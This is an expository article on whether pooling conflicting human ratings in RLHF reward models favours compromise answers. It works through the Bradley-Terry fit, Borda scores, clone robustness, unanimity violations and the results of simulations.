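# Do conflicting human ratings train language models to give compromise answers?

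## How a single reward score is learned from raters who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring model to those choices, then train the language model to write answers that score well. The method became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares it with instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert says RLHF largely teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

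Suppose a user asks whether a town should close its main street to cars. Answer A argues for closing it, answer B argues against, and answer C lists considerations on both sides without taking a position. Some raters like A best, others like B best, and none like C best. The scoring model must still give each answer a single score, and some researchers worry that the language model will learn to write C as a result.

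### From comparisons to scores

The reward score is learned from raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. Some interfaces also let raters indicate how strongly they prefer one answer. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale, which had no midpoint for a tie, but the developers reduced each rating to a binary signal before training. The training data therefore record which answer a rater preferred, but not by how much.

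Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only gaps matter: add five to every score and no prediction changes. For each recorded comparison the training loss is

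loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. Minimising the sum of these losses is the same as making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, sixty terms in the sum push the gap between their scores up and forty push it down. They balance when the predicted share equals the observed one, at r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The more the raters disagree, the smaller the gap the reward model learns. It would be about 2.9 if 95 raters chose A, and zero if 50 did.

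A small gap between two reward scores can mean different things. The formula fits cases where there is one true scale of quality and raters sometimes misread it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats RLHF as a kind of voting, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes raters interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noise around a common truth. But a 60–40 split could come from a hundred people who all waver, or from sixty firm supporters and forty firm opponents. Halpern and colleagues add that if each rater makes only one comparison, the data cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly into opposing camps.

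Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three possible jobs: extending the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for, supplying evidence about some fact (which may be what the community thinks), and deciding with some authority as members of a representative group. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers took the first view of the raters for their InstructGPT model. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Coyne notes that they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On that view, dissent is error and it makes sense to screen it out, but if raters have authority, their dissent is part of the decision. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question.

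### From scores to a trained model

The language model in training is a policy, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Developers adjust it to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

The base policy is the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from it: take the policy's own answers, and average the logarithm of new probability over old. The number β sets how hard the training pulls towards reward. (Lambert uses β for the inverse quantity, so the same formulas look upside down there.)

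This problem has an exact solution. Write the reward as (1/β) log exp(β r) and fold it into the logarithm, and the whole objective becomes, up to a constant, −1/β times a single KL divergence, between the policy and a reweighted copy of the base policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore that copy:

trained policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(β × r(y))

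Real training only approximates this result, but the formula is a good guide to what training optimizes for. Training reweights answers that the base policy could already produce, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The value of β determines how much a small gap in the ratings changes the policy. If the base policy writes A and B equally often and the raters prefer A 60–40, the trained policy writes A and B in a ratio of 60 to 40 at β = 1, matching the raters, and about 58 to 1 at β = 10. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, but it has the same optimum and therefore the same problem with disagreement.

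### Three things called averaging

People say that RLHF "averages" its raters, and they can mean at least three different operations.

When several raters judge the same pair of answers, developers may take a majority vote before training and keep only the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this on purpose. This involves little averaging, because a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split both become "A beats B". Nothing in the remaining data then keeps the gap between the two reward scores small, even when 40% of raters preferred B.

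Pooling has a milder effect. Every label goes into one reward model, with no record of who gave it, and a split among raters becomes a modest gap in scores, as in the arithmetic above. Training on the percentage of votes for A, which Coyne calls a scalar measure, has the same effect. Pooling happens even when each pair has a single rater, because the reward model generalises, so one person's choice on one prompt shifts the scores of similar answers elsewhere. The resulting score reflects an average of raters' choices, not how satisfied they are with the answers. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical shares of choices while differing in how much they value the answers on average.

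No step of RLHF computes the literal mean of two answers, a text halfway between them. If C ranks highest, it does so as a separate candidate with its own comparisons and score.

This is why the question is open. A majority vote or a pooled reward model can favour a middling answer, but neither has to.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that pooling conflicting judgments pushes models towards compromise answers, which lie between or combine the answers that different raters like best. One plausible alternative is majority dominance, where the model learns to give the answer that the largest group prefers. Another is that the conflicting labels cancel out, so the reward model learns no preference and training changes the policy little.

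The main-street example can produce all three. Assume that raters never waver and that they compare every pair equally often.

- Half the raters rank the answers A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair then splits evenly, so all three scores are equal. Being in the middle earns C nothing.
- Make the camps 60 and 40. Now A beats both other answers by 60 to 40 and takes the top score.
- Go back to equal camps and add a fourth answer D, a vaguer version of C which both camps place just below C and above the opposing side's answer. C still ties with A and with B, but it beats D every time, while A and B only split with D. C now comes first, although no rater ranks it first.

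Under ideal conditions, pooled scores rank answers by their Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This is why, in the last case, changing the set of answers on offer was enough to change the winner.

Experiments have produced similarly varied results. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained pooled reward models on simulated users with conflicting aims. In a maze task, the resulting policy headed for a wrong goal that suited none of the users. A wrong goal need not be a middle one, so this supports the compromise hypothesis less than it may seem to. Where one group was larger, the pooled reward reflected that group's preferences and not the minority's. A reward model built on GPT-2 was also tested on text comparisons with two simulated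 users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty. It predicted their choices 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. However, Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, and no single score can get more than half of the choices right when two equally represented users disagree on every pair.

When the raters' labels cancel, it is easy to mistake a hedged answer for a compromise produced by their disagreement. If the base policy already tended to write answers like C, the trained policy keeps writing them because training on those labels did not remove the tendency.

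### What it means that no rater endorses an answer

The complaint about compromise answers is that no rater would endorse them, and that phrase covers claims of very different strength.

The weakest is that the answer is nobody's first choice. C satisfies this in the example, as do most restaurants that a group of friends agrees on. The raters don't all prefer the same alternative, and it is far from obvious that anything has gone wrong.

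A stronger claim is that every rater would call C a bad answer if asked about it alone. Pairwise comparisons cannot establish this because they don't record whether a rater finds an answer acceptable. As Lambert stresses, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be poor. Researchers would have to ask raters directly whether C is acceptable.

The strongest claim is that everybody prefers one particular alternative. Suppose supporters and opponents alike ranked answer E, a frank case for a six-month trial closure, above C. A model that still favoured C would be going against the preference of every rater, and disagreement between raters couldn't justify this. It would violate the rule that social choice theorists call unanimity, or Pareto efficiency. Halpern and colleagues note that every standard voting rule satisfies it in the classical setting, so a training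 method that breaks it fails a very basic requirement.

People often present evidence for the weakest claim as if it supported the strongest. An answer can be the best a divided group can get even if it is nobody's favourite.

### The drivers and the tree

The same worry arose earlier in robotics. In imitation learning, a machine learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary curve-fitting to map situations to actions. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes what can go wrong when the demonstrations differ. In its example, experts avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time, and the cloned policy steers between the two and hits the tree.

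If left is coded as −1 and right as +1, and the machine outputs one steering angle a under squared error, the loss is (a + 1)² + (a − 1)² = 2a² + 2, which is smallest at a = 0, straight ahead. Stanford's lecture slides *Imitation Learning* (2025) describe this as a standard pitfall that is extremely common in practice, because several experts often contribute to one dataset. Poddar and colleagues apply the idea to RLHF, writing that a reward model fitted to users with diverging preferences averages those preferences in a way "akin to mode averaging in imitation learning".

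Much of the parallel fails, partly because the crash requires a continuous action and a policy whose probability distribution has only one peak. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that move among people, gives squared error for continuous actions and negative log-likelihood for discrete ones as the two usual losses for behaviour cloning. A policy trained with the log-likelihood loss can put half its probability on left, half on right and none on the tree. Language models choose from a discrete vocabulary, one token at a time, so they can likewise write A on some occasions and B on others. Some newer driving systems also use discrete actions. Slides from another Stanford course (2025) list Waymo's EMMA and Wayve's LINGO-2 as models that divide actions into discrete steps and predict them in sequence.

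The direction of the KL divergence also affects whether a policy compromises. Behaviour cloning, as Ke and colleagues analyse it, imposes an infinite penalty on a policy that gives zero probability to something the experts did, but no explicit penalty for doing things they never did. If some experts pass a tree on the left and others on the right, a single-peaked policy therefore spreads its probability over both sides and the tree between them. Reversing the divergence swaps the penalties, so the policy settles on one side and passes safely. RLHF uses the reversed direction, since its KL term averages over the policy's own answers, so a policy that cannot match its target exactly should tend to concentrate on one of the target's peaks.

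In Ke and colleagues' example, the target is the experts' behaviour, and its peaks are safe routes that somebody drove. In RLHF, the target is instead the base policy reweighted by the pooled reward. One reward function can have two peaks, with A and B both scoring high and C low, and then the policy will produce A or B. But if C has the highest pooled score, a peak-seeking policy will produce C, and will do so more reliably the larger β is.

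RLHF also has an advantage, because raters can read C and compare it with A and B, whereas no driver in the data tried the middle route or had a chance to reject it. And while the middle route leads into a tree, a balanced answer is the right one on some questions. So if averaging does harm in RLHF, most of that harm comes from the scores the reward model gives to the answers in the middle, before the policy is updated at all.

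## Theory of when pooled comparisons favour a compromise answer

Whether pooling favours a compromise answer depends first on how the reward model ranks the available answers. Under ideal conditions, it ranks them by Borda score, as noted in the first section.

### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt and a pool of candidate answers, and suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons between random pairs from the pool. They then know, for any two answers, the share of raters who prefer y to z. Call it P(y beats z). Suppose also that the reward model is unrestricted, meaning that each answer can have any score at all, whatever the other scores are. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y beats z) over random opponents z. (Some authors let y meet itself as well and count that as a tie. This pulls every Borda score towards one half but leaves the order alone.) The theorem is that, for any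 two answers y and y′,

r(y) > r(y′) if and only if Borda(y) > Borda(y′)

The proof is short. Write σ(t) for the share of votes that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts when the gap in scores is t. If r(y) rises slightly, the loss on comparisons between y and z changes at the rate

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)

which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum of the loss these differences must average out to zero over y's opponents, since otherwise moving r(y) would lower the loss further. Therefore

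Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The fitted model therefore matches each answer's average win rate exactly, even where it mispredicts particular match-ups. If y can also be compared with itself, the right-hand side is the same function of the score t for every answer. It is the average of σ(t − score) over all the scores in the pool. This function always increases with t, so a higher score means a higher Borda score, and vice versa.

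If an answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score grows, so no finite score is best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a single best fit, and proves that the scores still rank answers by Borda count.

The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula actually generated the outcomes. In 2009 Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova stated the theorem in close to its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. Their version holds regardless of why the labels conflict. The raters may have different values, one rater may be inconsistent, or the developers may have told some raters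 to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness.

Pairwise shares also don't show how many raters like an answer best. The first section's two equal camps rank the answers A, C, B and B, C, A, so every pair splits 50–50 and C is nobody's first choice. If half the raters instead rank them C, A, B and the other half B, A, C, every pair still splits 50–50, but C is the favourite of half the raters. The pooled data are identical in both cases, so a developer with only these shares can't check whether the top-scoring answer is anyone's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, of all the rules that award points by position in each rater's ranking, Borda is the only one that developers could compute from pairwise shares.

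### Why broadly acceptable answers do well

Suppose each rater ranks ten answers. The first beats nine others, the second beats eight, and the last beats none. Moving up from second place to first adds one win, the same as moving up from tenth to ninth. An answer that every rater puts second beats eight of the nine others, so its Borda score is 0.89. A polarising answer that some raters put first and the rest put last would need first place from 89% of raters to match that score.

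Siththaranjan and colleagues give the general form in terms of an answer's Borda score, which is the average, over raters, of its percentile among all the answers as each rater values them. How much a rater likes an answer affects its score only by changing how many other answers it ranks above. If a rater's values roughly follow a bell curve, percentiles change little at either extreme, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in a plain average of values.

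This is why Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptance over strong support. They also report the classic complaint from the voting theorists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki that Borda can systematically favour bland candidates, which many people find moderately acceptable, over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a numerical example of the complaint. Option a has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Option b has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, and option c has a value of 2 for everyone. Option a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, and its average value is 6, against 2.8 for b. But b has the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for a (counting self-comparisons as ties), because it beats c by 90 to 10, a much larger margin than a's.

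Ignoring strength of preference can also lead to majority dominance instead of favouring a bland compromise. In another of their examples, a company trains a chatbot for students applying to college, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off students mildly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, while the low-income students badly need that information. The reward model learns to give it a lower score because a mild preference and a strong one each count as one vote.

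### Three populations of raters

Small cases help show when the compromise answer wins. The first ones assume that each rater always prefers the same answer in a given pair, and that raters compare every pair equally often.

In this example, the raters are split equally into three groups. One wants the main street closed to cars, one wants it left open, and one wants it open only to buses. Each group's favourite answer argues for its position. A fourth answer, the hedge m, lists the considerations without recommending an option. Every group ranks its favourite first and m second, and is equally likely to prefer either of the other two.

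When m is compared with a favourite, one group votes for the favourite and two vote for m, so m wins 2 to 1. Votes between two favourites split evenly. The Borda score of m is therefore 2/3, or 0.67, and each favourite's is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3, or 0.44. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these vote shares exactly when the three favourites have the same score and m's score is higher by g = ln 2, or about 0.69, because σ(ln 2) = 2/3.

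The compromise answer m comes first only in the pooled model, as an artifact of averaging. A reward model trained on any one group would rank that group's favourite first. But on the votes alone, it is hard to call ranking m first a mistake, because for each alternative, two thirds of the raters prefer m. Any method that looks for an answer that beats every other head to head would also choose m, including Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the policy on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to a score.

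The votes don't measure how good m is. Suppose each group values its favourite at 1 and the other two at 0. Then m wins by the same margin whether every group values it at 0.9 or at 0.1. It is an excellent compromise at 0.9, but at 0.1 it is nearly worthless and wins because each group finds two of the three alternatives even worse.

If half the raters rank the answers A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A, all the scores are equal, as shown in the first section, and any hedging comes from the base policy. This is true at any value of β, because training multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, which cancels out when the probabilities are normalised. The same result holds for any set of answers if each rater can be paired with another who ranks them in the reverse order.

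If the two rankings stay the same but the first group makes up 60% of the raters, A has a Borda score of 0.6, C has 0.5 and B has 0.4. In the fitted model, A scores about 0.27 above C, and C about 0.27 above B. The majority's favourite, A, ranks first, and the compromise answer, C, ranks second.

The minority could change this result by misreporting its preferences. If its members claim to like C best and B second, C beats B unanimously and loses to A by 40 to 60. C's Borda score is then 0.7, enough to overtake A, and the minority gets its second choice instead of its last. Borda is well known for inviting this kind of tactical voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in RLHF therefore have an incentive to misreport. In this example, raters who did so would be producing a compromise answer deliberately, though a rater who sees only a few scattered pairs would find the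 tactic hard to plan.

### When the strength of preferences leaks into the votes

Raters who always choose the answer they prefer give the same vote whether their preference is strong or weak. Real people choose less consistently when two answers seem about equally good, so their votes contain some information about how strong their preferences are.

Take two equal camps again. Each values its own favourite at 1, the opposing answer at 0 and the hedge at h. A rater's chance of choosing one answer over another is σ(4 × the difference in value). The 4 is the steepness of choice: the higher it is, the more reliably raters pick what they prefer. The hedge then beats A with probability

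½ × [σ(4(h − 1)) + σ(4h)]

where the first term comes from A's supporters and the second from B's.

If h is 0.8, A's supporters choose the hedge over A 31% of the time, because they find it almost as good. B's supporters choose it over A 96% of the time. On average, the hedge beats A 64% of the time, and by symmetry it beats B just as often. If h is 0.2, the two groups choose the hedge over A 4% and 69% of the time, and it wins only 36% of the time on average. The camps are the same size in both cases and rank the three answers in the same order, so the difference comes entirely from the value of the hedge.

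The break-even point is h = 0.5, whatever the steepness, so pooling favours the hedge when raters value a middle position at more than half of what they value their own. The possible answers can be placed on a line from A to B, with the hedge halfway. If a rater's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their own view, small departures hardly matter and the hedge is worth 0.75. If it grows with the square root, even small departures matter a lot and the hedge is worth only 0.29. People probably feel the first way about how long an answer should be. Someone who thinks a practice is a grave moral wrong may feel the second way about an answer that calls it a matter of taste. In the second case, pooling favours the polarising answers, and the trained policy sometimes gives A and sometimes B.

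The hedge's advantage depends, a bit oddly, on raters being inconsistent. If the steepness rises from 4 to 20, so that raters almost always choose what they prefer, a hedge worth 0.8 beats A only 51% of the time. A's supporters then nearly always choose A and B's supporters nearly always choose the hedge, so the vote is almost tied again.

Wavering also changes the result of the 60–40 split. If 60% of raters favour A, the hedge has a value of 0.8 and the steepness is 4, then A beats B by almost exactly 60 to 40, as it did without wavering. But the hedge now beats A by 57 to 43 and gets the top score. A would need the support of about 75% of raters to come first. Whether pooling produces majority dominance or a compromise therefore depends on how the hedge does against each of the opposing answers, and can't be predicted from the split between those two alone.

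### How optimisation turns a lead into a habit

None of these gaps is large, but Halpern and colleagues warn that a high β can turn aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model into serious ones. The table shows the hedge's share of the trained policy's answers, assuming the base policy produces each candidate equally often.

| Raters | Hedge's score minus its best rival's | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
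|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, each with its own favourite | +0.69 | 40% | 91% | 99.7% |
| Two equal and opposite groups, never wavering | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 60–40 split, never wavering | −0.27 | 33% | 19% | 6% |
| Two equal groups that waver, hedge worth 0.8 | +0.56 | 47% | 89% | 99% |
| Two equal groups that waver, hedge worth 0.2 | −0.56 | 22% | 3% | 0.2% |

At β = 1, the trained policy still gives a mixture of answers in every row. At β = 10, it almost always gives one kind of answer, except where there was no gap for β to magnify. With a hedge worth 0.2, it sometimes answers A and sometimes B.

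The base policy matters less as β grows. In the three-group case, where pooled comparisons favour the hedge 2 to 1, suppose the base policy wrote the hedge only 1% of the time. Training at β = 1 would raise that to 2%, while training at β = 10 would raise it to 91%.

### Other ways to combine the same judgments

Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before training switch to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win, even if they then fit the same Bradley-Terry model. After the vote, every P(y beats z) is 1 or 0 (ties aside), so an answer's Borda score becomes the share of rivals it beats.

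Copeland counts a narrow win the same as a landslide, so compromise answers that rely on broad support rather than head-to-head wins no longer come first. In the example where option b came first by beating a weak third option by a wide margin, majority labels would put a first instead, because it beats both rivals. In the three-group case, however, the hedge beats every rival, so it still comes first. Its lead also grows, because every label involving it now records a win, and without some penalty on large scores that lead would grow without limit.

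A more radical change is to ask raters to score each answer instead of choosing between answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to such scores by least squares recovers the average value that raters place on each answer. In the three-group case each favourite has an average value of 1/3, so the hedge ranks first only if its average value is higher than 1/3. A hedge worth 0.1 would therefore lose, although it would win if the model were trained on comparisons from raters who always choose the answer they value more.

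Score regression can still pick a compromise, but it does so for a better reason, because the compromise has a higher average value. In the 60–40 case, A has an average value of 0.6, so regression picks a hedge worth 0.8 to everybody, whereas unwavering comparisons picked the majority's favourite. A small group with extreme scores can also swing the result of regression. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this would help the students who need the Pell Grant but could be quite dangerous elsewhere.

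In general, no method can recover these averages from comparisons, because populations with different averages can vote the same way. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everybody. If option b is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, its average is 1, so it is the better option. If b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, its average is −1, so it is the worse one. Raters who always choose the option they value more split 50–50 in both cases.

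Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank answers in the same order as their average values if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer (with a mild condition on its shape). This assumption is reasonable for ordinary noise but poor here, because a polarising answer has, almost by definition, a wider spread of values than a bland one. The condition therefore fails in just the cases where people worry about blandness.

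### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents are in the pool. In the first section's example with two equal camps, adding a vaguer version of the compromise answer made the compromise rank first. Adding such an answer can also move the compromise above the answer that a majority prefers.

In the earlier example of an unwavering 60–40 split, A leads with a Borda score of 0.6. Suppose the pool also contains D, a slightly worse version of C that both camps rank just below it. A beats all three rivals by 60 to 40, so its score stays at 0.6. C beats D every time, which raises C's score from 0.5 to (0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The compromise now scores higher than the majority's favourite, although no rater's preferences have changed. With one such inferior version in the pool, C wins unless A's camp makes up more than two thirds of the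 raters. With two, the camp needs more than three quarters, and with three, more than four fifths.

This only works if raters agree about which version is better. If they choose between C and D at random, both get 0.5 and A still scores highest. But raters seem likely to agree when one version is better written.

Duplicates can also hurt a compromise. In the example with options a, b and c, the broadly liked b had a Borda score of 0.60 and the polarising a had 0.57. Suppose the set also includes two exact copies of a, and raters choose at random between identical options. Then b loses three comparisons by 40 to 60, against a and its two copies, instead of one. Its score drops to 0.52, while a's drops only to 0.54, so a now ranks above b.

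Halpern and colleagues argue that language models are especially prone to this problem. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling from a model, which tends to produce many paraphrases of a few basic replies. How many versions of each reply the pool contains depends on the sampling and filtering, and has little to do with what raters want. If raters see five hedged answers of varying quality and one good answer on each side, the best hedged answer easily beats the four weaker ones.

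Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a formal requirement: adding a near-copy of an answer should leave the other scores almost unchanged, and the copy should score almost the same as the original. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large scores doesn't meet this requirement. They instead weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so each answer in a group of paraphrases gets a small weight. These weights depend on how distance between texts is measured, so developers still have to decide when two answers count as nearly the same. For example, a frank answer with one caveat and a hedge with one opinion could be close on one measure and far apart on another.

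### When everybody's preference loses

The analysis so far assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. Under that assumption, if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer always scores higher, because in each rater's ranking it beats the other answer and everything the other answer beats. Actual reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so this guarantee can fail.

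Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for linear reward models, which multiply each feature of an answer by a weight and add up the results. (Developers get such a model if they freeze a language model's internal representation of the text and train only a final layer on top.) Their counterexample is easier to follow with names for the features. Say that the reward model has two, support for closing the main street and clarity, and that there are three answers:

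- a is strongly for closure and clear, with features (2, 1).
- b is mildly for closure and clear, with features (1, 1).
- c is neutral and muddled, with features (0, 0).

Sixty per cent of the raters value support for closure and clarity equally, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The other 40% care only about avoiding support for closure, so they rank the answers c, b, a. Every pair splits 60–40, so the best fit leaves equal gaps of about 0.27 between a and b and between b and c, as in the 60–40 case above. Answers a and b differ by one unit in support for closure only, while b and c differ by one unit in both features, so the two gaps can be equal only if clarity has no weight.

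The next step adds a near-copy of each answer. The copy of c is slightly less favourable to closure than c, and clearer by twice that amount. All the raters prefer this copy to c, because the larger group gains more from the clarity than it loses on closure, and the smaller group prefers less support for closure. But the reward model puts almost no weight on clarity, so it scores the copy below c. The unanimous votes on this pair don't correct the error, because the two answers are so similar that their order barely affects the total loss.

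The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and practically any other convex loss that developers might use, and it holds even if every rater supplies a complete ranking. The proof as first published contains an incorrect parameter value, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that correcting it establishes the result. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can also violate unanimity. They construct a linear rule that always respects unanimity by filling the ranking from the top in Copeland order while forbidding any reversal of a unanimous preference. This rule relies on each rater's own ranking being one that a linear reward could produce.

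*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the problem as a limit on the size of the weights. Large gaps in score incur a high loss when raters contradict one another, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Most of the limited weight then goes to frequent or large differences between answers, and a small difference that everybody cares about may get none. The paper shows that limiting the size of the weights directly can make the fit reverse a preference even when there is only one rater, so disagreement does its damage here by imposing such a limit.

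More flexible reward models can also reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer, given suitable limits on the networks' parameters. For each level of flexibility, they construct a set of answers that is large enough to determine the model and on which the model reverses a unanimous preference. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Linear rewards do respect unanimity if at least two raters differ, the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. Covering all directions evenly isn't sufficient if those distances vary.

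A reward model could score a hedge above a frank answer that every rater prefers, such as one arguing for a six-month trial closure. But the theorems don't imply that reward models favour hedges in general. They show that a reward model can give too little weight to a quality that every rater values a little when it competes with features that raters disagree about. If that quality were even-handedness, the model would end up less balanced than any of its raters wanted.

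The theorems also don't show how often this happens. Nasipuri and colleagues measured it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups to discuss. Five people ranked four statements on each question, and each trial used 500 questions. A linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the preferences that only a majority held. Another linear model, fitted to the same features with a method that directly penalises such reversals, reversed 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the majority ones. A linear model could therefore have avoided most of the reversals, which came from the way Bradley-Terry training used the features.

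## Simulations in which the raters' preferences are known

With real raters, it is hard to tell whether a winning answer is a compromise, because nobody knows what each rater would have liked best. In a simulation, the experimenter decides what every rater values, generates comparisons from those values, trains a model on them, and can then check whether the winner was some group's favourite or something in between. Most simulations of conflicting raters use numbers or robots rather than text. Researchers often say that the pooled reward "averaged" the raters' preferences, but the behaviour they describe is usually closer to picking one side.

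### A safe option against polarising ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the simplest of these experiments. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, all raters value option a at a. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters value it at 2a and the other half at 0. The average value of every option a is therefore a, and the best option on average is 1, which half the raters value at 2.

Pooled learning instead favours an option just under 0.8, as the Borda scores show.

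- The option at 0.79 beats everything below it, which is 79% of the pool. It also beats the polarising options, a fifth of the pool, in the eyes of the half of raters who value them at nothing. That adds 10%, for a Borda score of 0.89.
- The option at 0.9 beats 90% of the pool in the eyes of the raters who like it. The others prefer every uncontroversial option to it and are indifferent among the polarising ones, so with ties counted as half it gets 10% from them. Its Borda score is 0.50.

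An uncontroversial option with average value a has a Borda score of a + 0.1, while a polarising one has a Borda score of a/2 + 0.05. An uncontroversial option with an average value of 0.46 therefore outranks a polarising one with an average value of 1, by 0.56 to 0.55. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of such options, its scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average values.

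Pooling clearly favours a safe option here, but that option isn't a blend. Half the raters place no value on the polarising options and like the safe one best, while the other half merely tolerate it. A model trained only on the first half would choose it too.

A small change to the set-up, which Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test, would make the same option a true averaging artifact. If each half of the raters loved a different half of the polarising options and placed no value on the rest, a model trained on either group alone would pick a polarising option near 1, worth 2 to that group. In a model trained on both groups, the option at 0.79 would still score 0.89, while the best polarising option would score only about 0.53. The pooled model would therefore pick an option that is worth 0.79 to everybody but is not the favourite of either group.

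Both results depend on the share of uncontroversial options in the pool, which is four fifths here. The best uncontroversial option comes first as long as that share is more than a third in the original version, or more than a fifth in the modified version.

### One rater with two tastes, or two raters with one each

A single reward score can represent divided preferences. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one rater comparing pairs of numbers from −10 to 10. A curve with peaks at −2.5 and 2.5 described the rater's preferences, and the chance of choosing a number was proportional to the curve's height there. A small neural network trained on about 33,000 comparisons learned a reward with both peaks and the dip between them.

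Dumoulin and colleagues nevertheless warn that methods like this could have trouble when raters have diverse viewpoints. A worked example with two bell curves of width 1, centred on −2.5 and 2.5, shows why. The relevant quantity is how often the midpoint, 0, beats one of the peaks.

If one rater's taste is the average of the two curves, the midpoint beats a peak in 8% of comparisons. If two raters have one curve each, it wins 52% of the time. The rater whose favourite is at that peak picks the midpoint in only 4% of cases, but the other rater almost always picks it because the peak is even further from their own favourite. The average of the curves is the same in both cases, but with two raters, each comparison is judged by someone who prefers the midpoint to the other rater's favourite.

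Poddar and colleagues' experiment that comes closest to literal blending is a toy one with four simulated raters, each with a reward shaped like a single bell curve. They report that the pooled reward averaged over the four peaks, while their own method, which infers the type of rater, recovered each peak separately.

However, the bell curves help produce the blend. A rater's reward is the logarithm of the curve's height, so dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the rater's favourite. This favours the middle, as the theory section showed, because a halfway option is then worth three quarters as much as a favourite.

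### What the robots did

Poddar and colleagues tested pooled rewards in several simulated control tasks, including the maze task from the first section. They conclude that the resulting policies fail by every group's standards, but their descriptions of the individual tasks are more varied.

| Task | What the raters disagreed about | Result with a pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | Which of two coloured goals to reach | Went to a wrong goal |
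| The same with more goals | Which of ten goals to reach | Settled on one rater's goal |
| Moving a box with a robot arm | Which of two spots to put it in | Chose a spot at random |
| Putting a bowl away at home | How to rank five places | Reward followed the majority, who preferred the desk |
| Tidying a kitchen | Whether to sort by function or material | Put agreed objects in the right place and followed one rule for the rest |

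(In the ten-goal maze, the description could refer either to the ordinary pooled model or to one that predicts a spread of rewards.)

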